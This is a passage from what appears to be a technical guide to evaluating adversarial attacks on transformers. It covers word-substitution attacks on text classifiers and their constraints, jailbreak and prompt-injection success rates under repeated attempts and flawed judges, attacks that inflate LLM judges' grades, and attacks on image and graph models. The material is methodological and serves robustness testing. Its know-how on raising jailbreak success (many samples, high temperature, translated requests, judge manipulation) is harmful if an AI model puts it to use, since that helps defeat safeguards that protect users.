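1. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence falls. It falls to 62% without "charming", to 80% without "spotless" and to 96% without "hotel" or "staff". The attack will therefore try "charming" first. It skips stop words such as "the" and "were".
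2. It looks up as many as 50 close neighbors of "charming" in a set of word vectors that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Neighbors must have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Say it finds "delightful", "endearing", "quaint", "seductive" and "charm".
3. A part-of-speech filter removes "charm", which is a noun. A sentence encoder, which turns whole sentences into vectors, removes "seductive" because the altered sentence is too far from the original.
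4. The attack queries the classifier with the remaining three. Confidence is 96% with "delightful", 85% with "endearing" and 58% with "quaint". None of them changes the prediction, so the attack keeps "quaint" and moves on.
5. For "spotless", it tries "immaculate" (56%), "clean" (47%) and "stainless" (41%). The last two make the classifier answer "negative", and the attack picks whichever keeps the sentence more similar, which is "clean".

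The result is "The hotel was clean and the staff were quaint." The attack changed two of the nine words and made 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates. If it had run out of words to try before the prediction changed, the review would have counted as robust. Most readers would probably still call the new review positive, but "quaint" is a doubtful synonym for "charming", and the attack has many more chances to make doubtful swaps in longer texts.

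Step 3 is also ambiguous. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each candidate with the original sentence, but their printed algorithm compares it with the sentence as altered so far. With the printed algorithm, many small changes can add up to a large one. The early adaptive attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense exceeded its pixel limit in the same way.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, by changing 6.1% of the words on average. On AG News, a set of news articles classified by topic, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, with 22.0% of the words changed. The attack depends heavily on the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on AG News fell only to 80.8%.

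### Misspellings and other synonyms

Three other common attacks also aim for any wrong class and also change one word at a time, but they differ from TextFooler in the other parts:

| Attack | Proposed changes | Which words come first | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbors in synonym vectors | Those whose deletion lowers confidence most | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
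| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | Those that matter most when hidden from the model | Number of character edits |
| PWWS | Synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | Those that combine high importance with an effective synonym | No similarity threshold |
| TextBugger | Misspellings and neighboring words | Those in the most important sentences | Sentence similarity |

Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug attack swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters. Many older classifiers replaced every word outside their dictionary with a single "unknown" token, so one wrong letter could turn a familiar word into that token. BERT instead splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, but the pieces of "charmnig" may carry little of the meaning of "charming".

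*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019) introduced PWWS and reported that its changes preserve meaning well and are hard for people to notice. However, TextAttack's version has no similarity threshold, so it can use synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. For example, it could replace a film's "plot" with "patch", as in a plot of land.

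TextBugger can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighboring letters, replace a letter with a look-alike such as "0" for "o", or substitute a nearby word. It uses the change that most lowers the classifier's confidence. A white-box version ranks words by their gradients.

Training a classifier to resist one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. When Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent classifier on TextFooler's examples, its accuracy rose from 2.2% to 29.6% under TextFooler and from 23.5% to 40.1% under DeepWordBug. But its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.9% on clean text and from 64.6% to 55.8% under HotFlip.

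### How the constraints set the result

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28. Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings, but they had asked whether the original and altered sentences were similar. People may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

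Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to find stricter thresholds: a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences. They also added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, or "agree", and the attack's success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Dataset | Task | TextFooler | With stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
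| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | Sentiment of short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | The same, with more varied text | 95.1% | 14.8% |

For a model with 86% clean accuracy on MR, these success rates correspond to 11.5% and 76.9% accuracy under attack. The model and the search are the same in both cases. Word similarity was the most important constraint. Removing it raised the success rate back to 53–87%, compared with 23–45% without the sentence threshold and 6–15% without the grammar checker.

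The constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. In its original paper, TextFooler succeeded more often than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, with a success rate of 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict settings. But it needed 4,432 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler, so a low query limit could put TextFooler ahead again.

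An attack with loose constraints can change the correct answer, a problem that image attacks with small limits mostly avoid. If the evaluator still counts the model's new answer as an error, accuracy under attack is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the earlier example, the model got 94 of 100 inputs right and the attack broke 75 of those. Suppose people find that 30 of the 75 altered texts no longer deserve their original label. Counting only the other 45 as broken raises accuracy under attack from 19% to 49%. The 49% is an upper bound again, since the attack might have found valid changes to the 30 texts if it had kept searching.

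Strict thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they reject some good synonyms. The low success rates in the table may therefore overstate BERT's robustness. It makes sense to report results at more than one threshold and to have people check a sample from each.

### What people accept: Adversarial GLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built such human checks into a benchmark. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests:

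- SST-2: is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- QQP: do two questions mean the same thing?
- MNLI: does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither?
- RTE: does one sentence imply another?
- QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question?

The benchmark draws on 14 attack methods. Some change words, some rephrase sentences or add distracting text, and some rely on examples that people wrote. For the automatic rewording attacks, Wang and colleagues generated examples against each of BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT-like model with improved training) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and kept only those that also fooled the other two. They then discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, and sentence-level examples that differed too much from the original. Five people labeled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark only if at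 least four chose the original label.

Annotators never saw most of the rejected automatic examples, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that around 90% of the automatic examples change the meaning or mislead people is too strong. For word-level attacks on SST-2, 61.5% of examples failed to fool the other models, a test that doesn't measure validity, and another 16.0% changed too many words. Annotators rejected 12.0%, which left about 10%.

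Annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level examples they saw, depending on the task. They rejected 57–78% of TextFooler's examples but only 22–54% of TextBugger's misspellings. Even these shares probably overstate the problem somewhat. On unaltered MNLI sentences, individual annotators were right 80.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, a quarter of those sentences would also fail the four-out-of-five rule (9% for SST-2). Mixing unaltered sentences into the annotators' work would have provided a baseline.

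Still, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attack methods fooled classifiers with text that was often unnatural and didn't properly keep its original label. An evaluator can't assume that text with a high similarity score avoids these problems.

### Comparing defenses under the same settings

Papers on text defenses used to choose their own synonym lists, query limits and shares of changed words, so their results weren't comparable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defenses on BERT with one set of limits:

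- at most 50 synonyms per word
- a sentence similarity of at least 0.84
- at most 30% of words changed on AG News and 10% on IMDB
- at most 50 queries per word of text

They set the first and third limits by relaxing them until accuracy barely fell any further. The 10% limit is less strict than it looks because IMDB reviews are long. The attacker can change about 21 words in an average 208-word review, compared with 13 in a 44-word AG News text.

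Li and colleagues also barred defenses from using the attacker's synonym list, and required any defense that classifies many altered copies of a text to average the copies' scores instead of counting votes. BERT-Attack finds replacements by hiding a word and asking BERT to fill the gap. These are some of the results on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Defense | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
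|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Training on stored attack examples | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| RanMASK (hides random words) | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| SAFER (swaps in random synonyms) | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| FreeLB (adversarial training on word vectors) | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ (FreeLB without its size limit) | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

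All eleven defenses beat the undefended model on both AG News and IMDB under all three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger). The gains range from 1.6 points, which could be sampling noise, to 37.6 points, and the rankings vary with the dataset and attack. Training on stored attack examples was second-best against TextFooler on AG News but tied for last on IMDB. FreeLB++ ranked first in five of the six combinations of dataset and attack, but seventh against BERT-Attack on AG News.

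The restrictions made a large difference. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 78.6% with voting, which would have put it far ahead of every defense in the table, but with averaging it tied for fifth. Suppose a synonym lowers the classifier's confidence from 95% to 80% on each of 100 copies. The attacker can see from the average score that the change helped, but the vote is still 100 to 0 and gives the attacker no signal to follow, much as in gradient masking. Access to the attacker's synonym list also helped SAFER, raising its accuracy from 31.8% to 46.6%.

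Averaging makes the comparison fairer, but it also changes the defense. If the real system uses votes, an evaluator can create the altered texts by attacking the averaging version and then test them on the voting version, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax.

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own method, so its lead deserves some caution. When they relaxed the same size limit in PGD-K, another form of adversarial training, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 21.8% to 45.2%. Some of FreeLB++'s lead over the older methods may therefore come from better tuning.

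### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers still use old attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, partly because TextAttack has limited support for newer attacks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses only TextFooler to compare its method with eleven other defenses on BERT. It samples 500 reviews for a comparison on IMDB, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

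All these attacks can run without gradients, but there is as much reason to start with a white-box attack for text as for images. *WADBERT* (2026) included one in its tests of a BERT-based detector for malicious web requests. Under five attacks, the detector's accuracy ranged from 63.23% to 83.92%. The white-box attack, which ranks words by gradient, had the highest success rate on both datasets. *WADBERT* also warns that its similarity scores, 0.92 and 0.97 for BERT-Attack, don't guarantee that an altered request is valid or still harmful. Sending the altered requests to a real server would test both properties better than any sentence encoder could.

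*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, as a detector of AI-written text after adversarial training. When words were replaced with synonyms, its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random AI-written text above a random human one, was 0.962. But users of such a detector can tolerate few false accusations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught only 53.3% of AI-written texts after a mix of word changes and 51.2% after paraphrasing.

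Language models can also classify text without task-specific training. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives an instruction and a text, answers in words, and a program maps the answer to a class. An altered text counts as adversarial if it keeps its meaning and the model misclassifies it. Changing the instruction instead would be a different threat model. If the attacker sees only the answer, TextFooler has no confidence scores to guide its search, so high accuracy under attack may reflect the unguided search rather than robustness. The evaluator should give the attack the probabilities of the class names where possible, and must decide in advance how to count refusals and answers that match no class.

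### Stored sentences and fresh attacks

Adversarial GLUE is a fixed set of altered sentences. Every model is tested on the same 4,978 examples, many of which people have already checked, and runs only once on each. Running a new attack takes many more queries. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, or about 1.1 million for 1,000 reviews.

Adversarial sentences saved from an earlier attack are tailored to the weaknesses of the model that was attacked. Jin and colleagues collected IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered until a recurrent network misclassified them. BERT classified 87.9% of these reviews correctly, although attacking BERT directly reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. Saved sentences transferred better in the entailment task SNLI, where models other than the one attacked classified 49.4% to 67.7% of them correctly.

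Stored adversarial sentences are most misleading when an evaluator compares a defended model with its undefended version. If every sentence fooled the undefended model, that model scores 0%, and any defense that changes which sentences the model gets wrong will show a gain. Even random guessing can look robust by comparison, since it would score about 50% on Adversarial GLUE's SST-2 sentences, where a large BERT model scored 33.0%.

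Wang and colleagues acknowledge this concern but argue that their filtering solves it, because ELECTRA, a model they didn't use to build the examples, scored lower on average than RoBERTa (41.7% against 50.2%). But ELECTRA scored lower only on MNLI and RTE, and did at least as well as RoBERTa on the other three tasks. The filtering probably makes the examples more transferable, but it doesn't make the set equally hard for every model.

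The benchmark is still useful for finding inconsistent defenses. The training method SMART raised RoBERTa's average score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. RoBERTa improved on only two tasks, QQP and RTE, and its 25-point gain on RTE was on just 304 examples. Its scores fell on the other three tasks.

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) applies a set of predefined surface changes to text instead of running an automated attack that searches for weaknesses. This can measure a classifier's robustness to those changes, but not to an attacker who adapts to its outputs. To support a claim about adversarial robustness, an evaluator needs to run a new attack on each model, and can include the saved altered sentences as an additional attack.

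### What to report for a text result

- The dataset, the number of texts and how the evaluator sampled them, with clean accuracy on those same texts.
- All four parts of each attack, including the software version, the source of the synonyms and every threshold. The name "TextFooler" isn't enough: Jin and colleagues give its word-similarity threshold as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.
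- Whether the similarity check compares each altered text with the original or with the previous version.
- The largest share of words the attacker may change, and how many words that is in a typical text.
- The query limit, and how many attacks stopped because they reached it.
- What the attacker sees: gradients, scores, votes or only labels.
- Whether the defense had access to the attacker's synonym list or trained on the same attack.
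- Accuracy under each attack, and the share of texts that survived all of them, even if the paper also uses one minus the attack success rate, as *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) does.
- The share of successful examples that kept their correct label according to people who didn't know which texts were altered. The sample should include examples from the defended and undefended models, along with some unaltered texts.
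- Whether the attack was fresh or stored and, if stored, which models it was built on.
- The altered texts themselves, so that others can check them.

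## Testing large language models

A classifier outputs one of a few labels, which a program can compare with the correct one. A large language model answers in free text, so a person or another model has to judge whether the attack worked. The attacker can also interfere in more places, because the input usually combines an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?") with content (the review), and sometimes an image. Someone who posts a review can alter only the content, while a chatbot's user can write the whole input, so the threat model has to state which parts the attacker controls.

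The attacker's goal varies too. In a classification task, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help with something harmful that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content such as a web page, hoping that the model will follow them instead of the user's.

### Accuracy under altered instructions

Many applications reuse one instruction for thousands of examples, so a single bad instruction can spoil all the answers. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to measure this effect. The benchmark was originally called PromptBench, which is now the name of a larger software library (*PromptBench*, 2023) that includes adversarial prompts.

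The benchmark leaves the examples alone and alters only the instruction. It uses seven attacks at four levels, with TextFooler and similar attacks on classifiers supplying the changes to characters and words:

| Level | Change to the instruction | Average performance drop, by attack |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos | 21%, 17% |
| Word | Synonyms and similar words | 31%, 33% |
| Sentence | Irrelevant text at the end | 12%, 11% |
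| Meaning | New wordings, translated into English from six languages | 22% |

The eight tasks are sentiment, grammar, duplicate sentences, inference between sentences, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. Since accuracy and translation scores use different scales, Zhu and colleagues report a relative measure, the performance drop rate:

$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{performance with the altered instruction}}{\text{performance with the original instruction}}.$$

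If a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly with the original instruction and 60% with the altered one, the relative drop is 1 − 60/90, or 33%. The formula resembles the one for the attack success rate, but the drop can be negative because an altered instruction can also correct some earlier errors.

The ratio does not show how close a model is to guessing. On a two-class task, a fall in accuracy from 55% to 50% is a relative drop of only 9%, although the model now does no better than chance. A fall from 95% to 76% is a relative drop of 20%, but that model is still useful.

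Average performance drops ranged from 69% for Vicuna-13B and 51% for Llama 2 13B to 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for both GPT-4 and UL2, an older Google model. The GPT-4 and UL2 figures aren't comparable, because Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on adversarial instructions built for ChatGPT. Building them for GPT-4 would have been too expensive, since finding one instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset, or 100,000 model calls for 1,000 examples. Instructions built for one model generally had little effect on others. For example, the most damaging word-level instructions built for ChatGPT lowered the performance of T5-large by only 5%. GPT-4 may therefore be much less robust than its 8% drop suggests.

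Adding three solved examples to the instruction reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%, which suggests that an evaluator should test a defense both with and without examples. An altered instruction can also make a model reply in a full sentence instead of with the expected word, which is another reason to count separately the answers that match no class.

### Altered content on newer models

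The models in PromptRobust date from 2023 or earlier. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes newer ones, such as GPT-5. It tests language models as judges, which grade the answers of other models. The attacker writes the answer and can add text meant to raise its grade, but can't change the judge's instructions. The study covers 15 attacks, 8 defenses, 13 judge models and 8 tasks, and starts from answers that people had confirmed to be poor.

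The judges either scored a single answer or chose between the poor answer and a good reference answer, seeing the pair in both orders. On translation, the strongest attack succeeded in 94.55% of cases with single scores and 51.06% with pairs. Success with pairs means the judge failed to choose the good answer, so the judges did about as well as random guessing.

The 94.55% probably overstates how often the attack raised a grade. Li and colleagues subtract the change in an automatic measure of the answer's quality from the change in its grade, and count any positive result as a success. Suppose the judge gives an answer 4 out of 10 before and after the attack, but the added text lowers its measured quality from 0.62 to 0.60. The result is 0 − (−0.02) = 0.02, which counts as a success although the grade didn't change.

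Newer models were no more robust by this lenient criterion. Over seven attacks, the average success rate was 71.26% against GPT-4o, 82.82% against GPT-5 and 92.10% against gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The average size of the effect, which is more informative, was about 1.2 points out of 10 for GPT-5 and 2.6 for gpt-oss-120B.

The judge's instructions mattered as much as the model. With pairs of translations, one attack against Mistral-7B succeeded in 37.50% of cases under simple instructions, 96.25% under more detailed instructions and 14.17% under instructions that Li and colleagues had optimized. Reports should therefore include the judge's full instructions along with its name.

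### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Li and colleagues tested judges of quality, but tests of refusals depend on judges too. The usual measure there is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Let $\alpha$ be the true share, with one answer per request. If the judge flags a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

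$$\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models appear to differ. Both models have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. On model A, it flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On model B, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

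The same judge errors can hide the effect of a good defense. Even if a defense stops every harmful answer from model B, the measured rate is still 30%. A defense can also change the judge's error rates by changing how the model writes, so the evaluator should estimate those rates separately for the defended and undefended models.

With known error rates, the evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate:

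$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For model B, (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) gives the correct 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error rates from answers that people have also labeled, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. For a judge with the error rates of model B and a measured rate of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labeled answers, even with unlimited test data.

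*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates get much worse as the judge's accuracy approaches chance, and can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge flags 55% of harmful answers, and flags 45% of the harmless answers in the labeled set but 50% of those from the model under test. If the true success rate is 10%, the measured rate is 50.5% and the corrected rate is 55%.

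Some widely used safety judges may do little better than chance on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on 6,642 answers from attacked models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above 50%. But people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The low accuracy is compatible with the good results that judges had in earlier tests. For example, a judge that is right about 99% of 800 obvious refusals and 55% of 200 flagged answers has an overall accuracy of 90%.

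*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of answers flagged by the judge that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate. This correction can only lower a rate, because people never checked the unflagged answers for harmful ones the judge missed.

Judges also differ because they define success differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, the success rate was 96.0% according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. These attacks ranked first by the phrase check and last by the language model. Nguyen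 and colleagues read 50 final answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

A low attack success rate isn't enough to show that a defense is useful, since a model that refuses every request scores 0%. For language models, the counterpart of clean accuracy is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers properly.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so someone who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

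$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. A model that looks safe in a test with one attempt may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who tries many times.

The calculation applies to a single request, and using an average over many requests can badly overestimate the risk. If half the requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is also 2%, but the success rate after 100 attempts is 49%. Measured success rates can also rise more slowly than the average would predict. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7%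 chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences in success probability between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of requests that withstand every attempt shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-a}$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ depends on how many requests have a success probability near zero. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of requests that withstood every attempt fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, which implies $a\approx0.25$. If the trend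 continued, the success rate would reach about 79% after 1,000 attempts.

More attempts can change which attack looks strongest. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen. Comparisons of defenses should therefore report attack success rates at several numbers of attempts.

Collecting more answers to each request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 is 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, with no jailbreak, and collected 100 answers to each. The attack success rate was 100% according to the phrase check, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to the language model used as a judge. An informal reading put it at about 42%. Some of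 the flagged answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Even so, Llama 2 probably gave a harmful answer to many requests that it would usually refuse.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

Some comparisons give one method far more attempts than another. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing a model's decoding settings, which control how it picks each word, succeeded on 89% of requests, while an attack that optimizes the prompt succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first method had 392 answers per request (8 from each of 49 settings) and the second had one. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

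Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the decoding settings. Raising one of these, the temperature, makes less likely words more common. With one answer per request, success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With the best of 49 answers, success rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success, which barely affects a single attempt but matters a lot over many.

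Attacks should be compared with a baseline that repeats the plain request as many times as the attack is attempted. In one study, sending each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature succeeded for 83% of requests. This is close to the 88% that another study reported for its best jailbreak, though the two studies used different judges.

The requests vary in quality. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from one published set and concluded that a full answer would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The test counts answering the harmless ones as a failure, even though it is the correct behavior. Small sets also make the results noisy. With 50 requests, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of seven percentage points.

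Reusing a fixed set of attack prompts is also a problem, as reusing stored sentences is for text classifiers, because developers can block known prompts without making the model more robust to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses using attacks adapted to them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had originally reported near-zero attack success.

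Companies' own reports don't yet solve these problems. In 2026, VentureBeat compared what four companies publish about prompt injection. It found that Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google published no such benchmark for Gemini 3, so readers can't rank the three models from these figures.

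### Models that also take images

A vision-language model usually passes an image through an encoder, often a version of CLIP, and gives the resulting vectors to a language model along with the text. An attacker can use PGD on the image even though the output is text, but the gradient must pass through both the language model and the encoder.

One defense is to make only the encoder robust. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tune an encoder $\phi$ so that attacked images produce nearly the same vectors as the original encoder $\phi_0$ produces for clean ones:

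$$\min_\phi\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert\phi(x_i')-\phi_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2.$$

This needs no labels. The new vectors stay close to the old ones, so the robust encoder can replace the original in a model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model.

To test such a replacement, an evaluator attacks the model with each encoder in turn and compares the results on several tasks:

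- **Captioning.** The attack lowers the probability of captions that people wrote for the image. The evaluator then generates a new caption and scores its similarity to the human ones, usually with CIDEr. A less probable reference caption doesn't guarantee a worse new one, so the evaluator should keep the lowest score from several attacks.
- **Question answering.** The attack lowers the probability of the correct answer or raises that of a chosen wrong one. Standard scoring compares the model's answer with those of ten people and gives full credit if at least three agree with it. Exact matching can mark "a red bus" wrong when people wrote "red", so answers need the same format before and after the attack.
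- **Zero-shot classification.** The evaluator encodes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. This involves no text generation, and the usual attacks on image classifiers work directly.

Captioning and question answering take much longer to attack than classification because every gradient step runs through a language model with billions of parameters. If a step takes half a second and the attack uses 100 steps for each of ten reference answers, one image takes over eight minutes, 500 images take almost three days, and 5,000 take about a month. The evaluator has to repeat this for every encoder and perturbation limit.

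Schlarmann and colleagues used 500 images per dataset to attack captioning and question answering, and 1,000 to attack classification. These samples are large enough to show that an ordinary encoder fails almost completely while a robust one keeps much of its accuracy, but too small to rank two robust encoders that are two points apart.

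## Attacking graph transformers and transformers for other data

Graphs, like text, are difficult to attack with small changes because they are discrete. An attacker can add or remove a link between two nodes but can't change it slightly. Node classification assigns a class to each node, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network. Graph classification assigns one class to the whole graph, such as whether a tree of retweets spreads fake news.

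Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. An edge-flip attack adds or removes links by flipping entries of $A$. The perturbation limit is the maximum number of flips, which papers usually state as a percentage of the graph's links. A node-injection attack adds new nodes and links them to existing ones. Attackers can change the graph after training (evasion) or before it (poisoning), and can target one node (a local attack) or accuracy over all nodes (a global attack).

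Trying every combination of edge flips is infeasible even on small graphs. A graph with 117 nodes has 6,786 pairs of nodes, so there are about $6\times10^{31}$ ways to flip ten of them. The usual gradient attack therefore gives each pair a probability of being flipped. PGD adjusts these probabilities to raise the loss while keeping their sum within the limit on flips, then draws several real graphs from them and keeps the most damaging one. PRBCD, a version of PGD, saves memory by working on random blocks of pairs. For both attacks, the model must be able to process a graph in which a link is, say, 30% present.

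### Making a graph transformer smooth

Ordinary attention lets every node use information from every other node, regardless of links. Graph transformers account for links mostly through positional encodings, which are numbers computed from the graph that describe a node's position in it. Many of these encodings are defined only when each link is either fully present or absent. Graphormer, for example, looks up a learned vector for each node's degree, the number of links it has. The table has entries for degrees 3 and 4 but none for 3.3, so the loss has no gradient with respect to a link.

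Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, designed the first adaptive attacks for these models. They replace each troublesome part with a smooth version that follows three principles:

1. On any real graph, the smooth model gives the same output as the original.
2. Between real graphs, its output changes continuously and has a gradient almost everywhere.
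3. It doesn't take much more time or memory than the original.

The first principle is stricter than the rule for smooth stand-ins in image defenses, which only have to be close to the original step.

For Graphormer's degrees, the smooth version interpolates between the two nearest entries in the table. If $d$ is the whole part of the fractional degree and $\eta$ the remainder, the encoding is

$$\tilde z=(1-\eta)\,z_d+\eta\,z_{d+1}.$$

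Suppose a node has three links and the attack gives a fourth a probability of 0.3. If the encodings for three and four links are $z_3=(0.2,-0.5)$ and $z_4=(0.6,0.1)$, the node's encoding becomes $0.7z_3+0.3z_4=(0.32,-0.32)$. Its derivative with respect to the link's probability is $z_4-z_3=(0.4,0.6)$, which the attack uses to estimate how adding the link would affect the model. At probabilities of 0 and 1, the encoding equals $z_3$ and $z_4$, respectively.

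Graphormer also adds a learned number to each attention score according to how many steps apart the two nodes are. For the attack, Foth and colleagues treat a link with probability $p$ as having length $1/p$. If two nodes are three steps apart and the attack gives a direct link a probability of 0.4, their distance becomes 2.5, and the model uses the average of its learned numbers for distances 2 and 3. Below a probability of one third, the direct link is longer than the existing path, so it doesn't affect the distance. The attack then gets no gradient from the distance encoding, although the degree encoding still provides one.

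The study covers five architectures. Two of them also use message passing, the older approach to graphs, in which each node updates itself using only its neighbors.

| Model | Where the links enter | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Degrees and distances between nodes | Interpolation |
| SAN | Eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links; separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs | Approximate change in the eigenvectors; attention weighted by link probability |
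| GRIT | Probabilities of random walks; degrees | Only fractional links and degrees |
| GPS | The same eigenvectors; message passing alongside attention | As in SAN; messages weighted by link probability |
| Polynormer | Attention restricted to neighbors in the local layers | Attention weighted by link probability |

An injected node belongs to the graph only if another node links to it, so the attack assigns it a probability of belonging. If it has a 50% chance of a link to one existing node and a 20% chance of a link to another, this probability is $1-0.5\times0.8=0.6$. The attack multiplies the attention that the injected node receives from other nodes by this probability.

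### What the attacks found

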